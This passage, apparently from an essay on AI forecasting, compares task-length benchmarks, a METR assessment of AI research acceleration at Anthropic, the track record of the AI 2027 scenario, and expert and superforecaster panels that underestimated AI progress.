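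By October, the OECD's continuing path had reached about 9 hours. AI had passed the path months earlier on METR's tasks, but it was still well below it on OpenAI's, which represent work inside a leading laboratory. Agents were not yet succeeding half the time on OpenAI tasks of 2 to 4 hours. This result doesn't make the OECD's figure correct, since that figure was based on METR's tasks, but it is more relevant to a company deciding how much work to hand over to AI. METR notes that its own tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and that AI does worse on messier ones.

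In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam argues from such data that popular forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do on real research. He focuses on the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, which has grown much more slowly. OpenAI's figures are consistent with this. A rough S-shaped curve fitted to each month's two success rates gives a 50% task length of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, while the 80% task length rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. These values are only illustrative because they lie mostly outside the range that OpenAI measured. iXBT also reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. Still, someone who has to rely on AI's answers without checking them could reasonably see little progress in a year when others saw a great deal.

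Evidence from Anthropic's unreleased models points the other way. METR investigated the company for 11 weeks, and *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports the main findings. Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's version of Epoch's index. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

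Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* why outsiders could miss the acceleration. Based on the public models alone, progress can look like a single jump at Mythos with no other change of pace, but that interpretation no longer fits once the unreleased models are included. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method could detect a doubling of pace in about three months, but only with a steady supply of published scores.

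The finding concerns only one company, which could be catching up with competitors on some tests while the overall frontier advances at the same pace as before. METR also discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning. Despite these limits, a regulator deciding when to inspect a laboratory should not treat the public index as a measure of the laboratory's internal AI capabilities.

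### How *AI 2027* did against its own dates

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, gives dates for a radical trajectory in which AI systems take over more and more of AI research and superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027. Because it includes figures for particular months, critics could begin grading its accuracy within the year.

In August 2025 the forum user Aaron Staley compared a prediction in *AI 2027* with actual results, in the discussion thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025). *AI 2027* predicted that AI would score 85% on a test of software repairs by the end of that month. The best score had risen from about 64% when the scenario came out to 75%, about half of the predicted gain.

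The authors graded their 2025 predictions in early 2026. They found that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. If that pace continued, an event that the scenario placed 24 months after publication would happen after 37 months.

*AI 2027* was therefore too fast as a forecast for 2025, but it held as an upper bound on those quantities and was low enough to be useful. However, Mowshowitz puts the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario, so one detailed scenario cannot serve as a bound on every quantity it mentions. A planner who had used *AI 2027* as an upper limit would have been prepared for the benchmark results but not for the speed of AI research, which drives the rest of the scenario.

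The dates also let readers correct the scenario without abandoning it. A reader who learns that progress ran at 65% of the expected pace can postpone the later events and keep watching the same measures. Without dates, its authors could have claimed that everything was on schedule.

### What the forecasting panels missed

The Forecasting Research Institute runs panels of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests. In a 2022 tournament, it asked both groups about several AI benchmarks and when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

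AI reached that level in July 2025. The superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by then at 2.3%, and the experts had put it at 8.6%. Across this result and three benchmarks, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to progress as fast as what happened, and the experts 24.6%.

The four misses in the same direction are weaker evidence against the forecasts than four independent misses would be, because better training methods raised all the scores together. A forecaster who underestimated those methods would have missed every time. In the extreme case, the four count as one miss on an outcome with a 2.3% chance, which is still a poor result. In 2026 the institute reported that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert on its newer panel was also substantially underestimating progress.

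The superforecasters' tendency to start from how often things have happened before may have made their forecasts less accurate. This approach is sensible for most questions, but in 2022 AI had few past successes in olympiad mathematics.

A ministry that ruled out every outcome that the superforecasters gave less than a 5% chance would have excluded the gold medal, even though nobody in 2022 had shown that AI could not reach it by 2025. Panels can estimate what is likely, but a planner who wants a bound should ask them what they know that would prevent the result, and how sure they are that it would.
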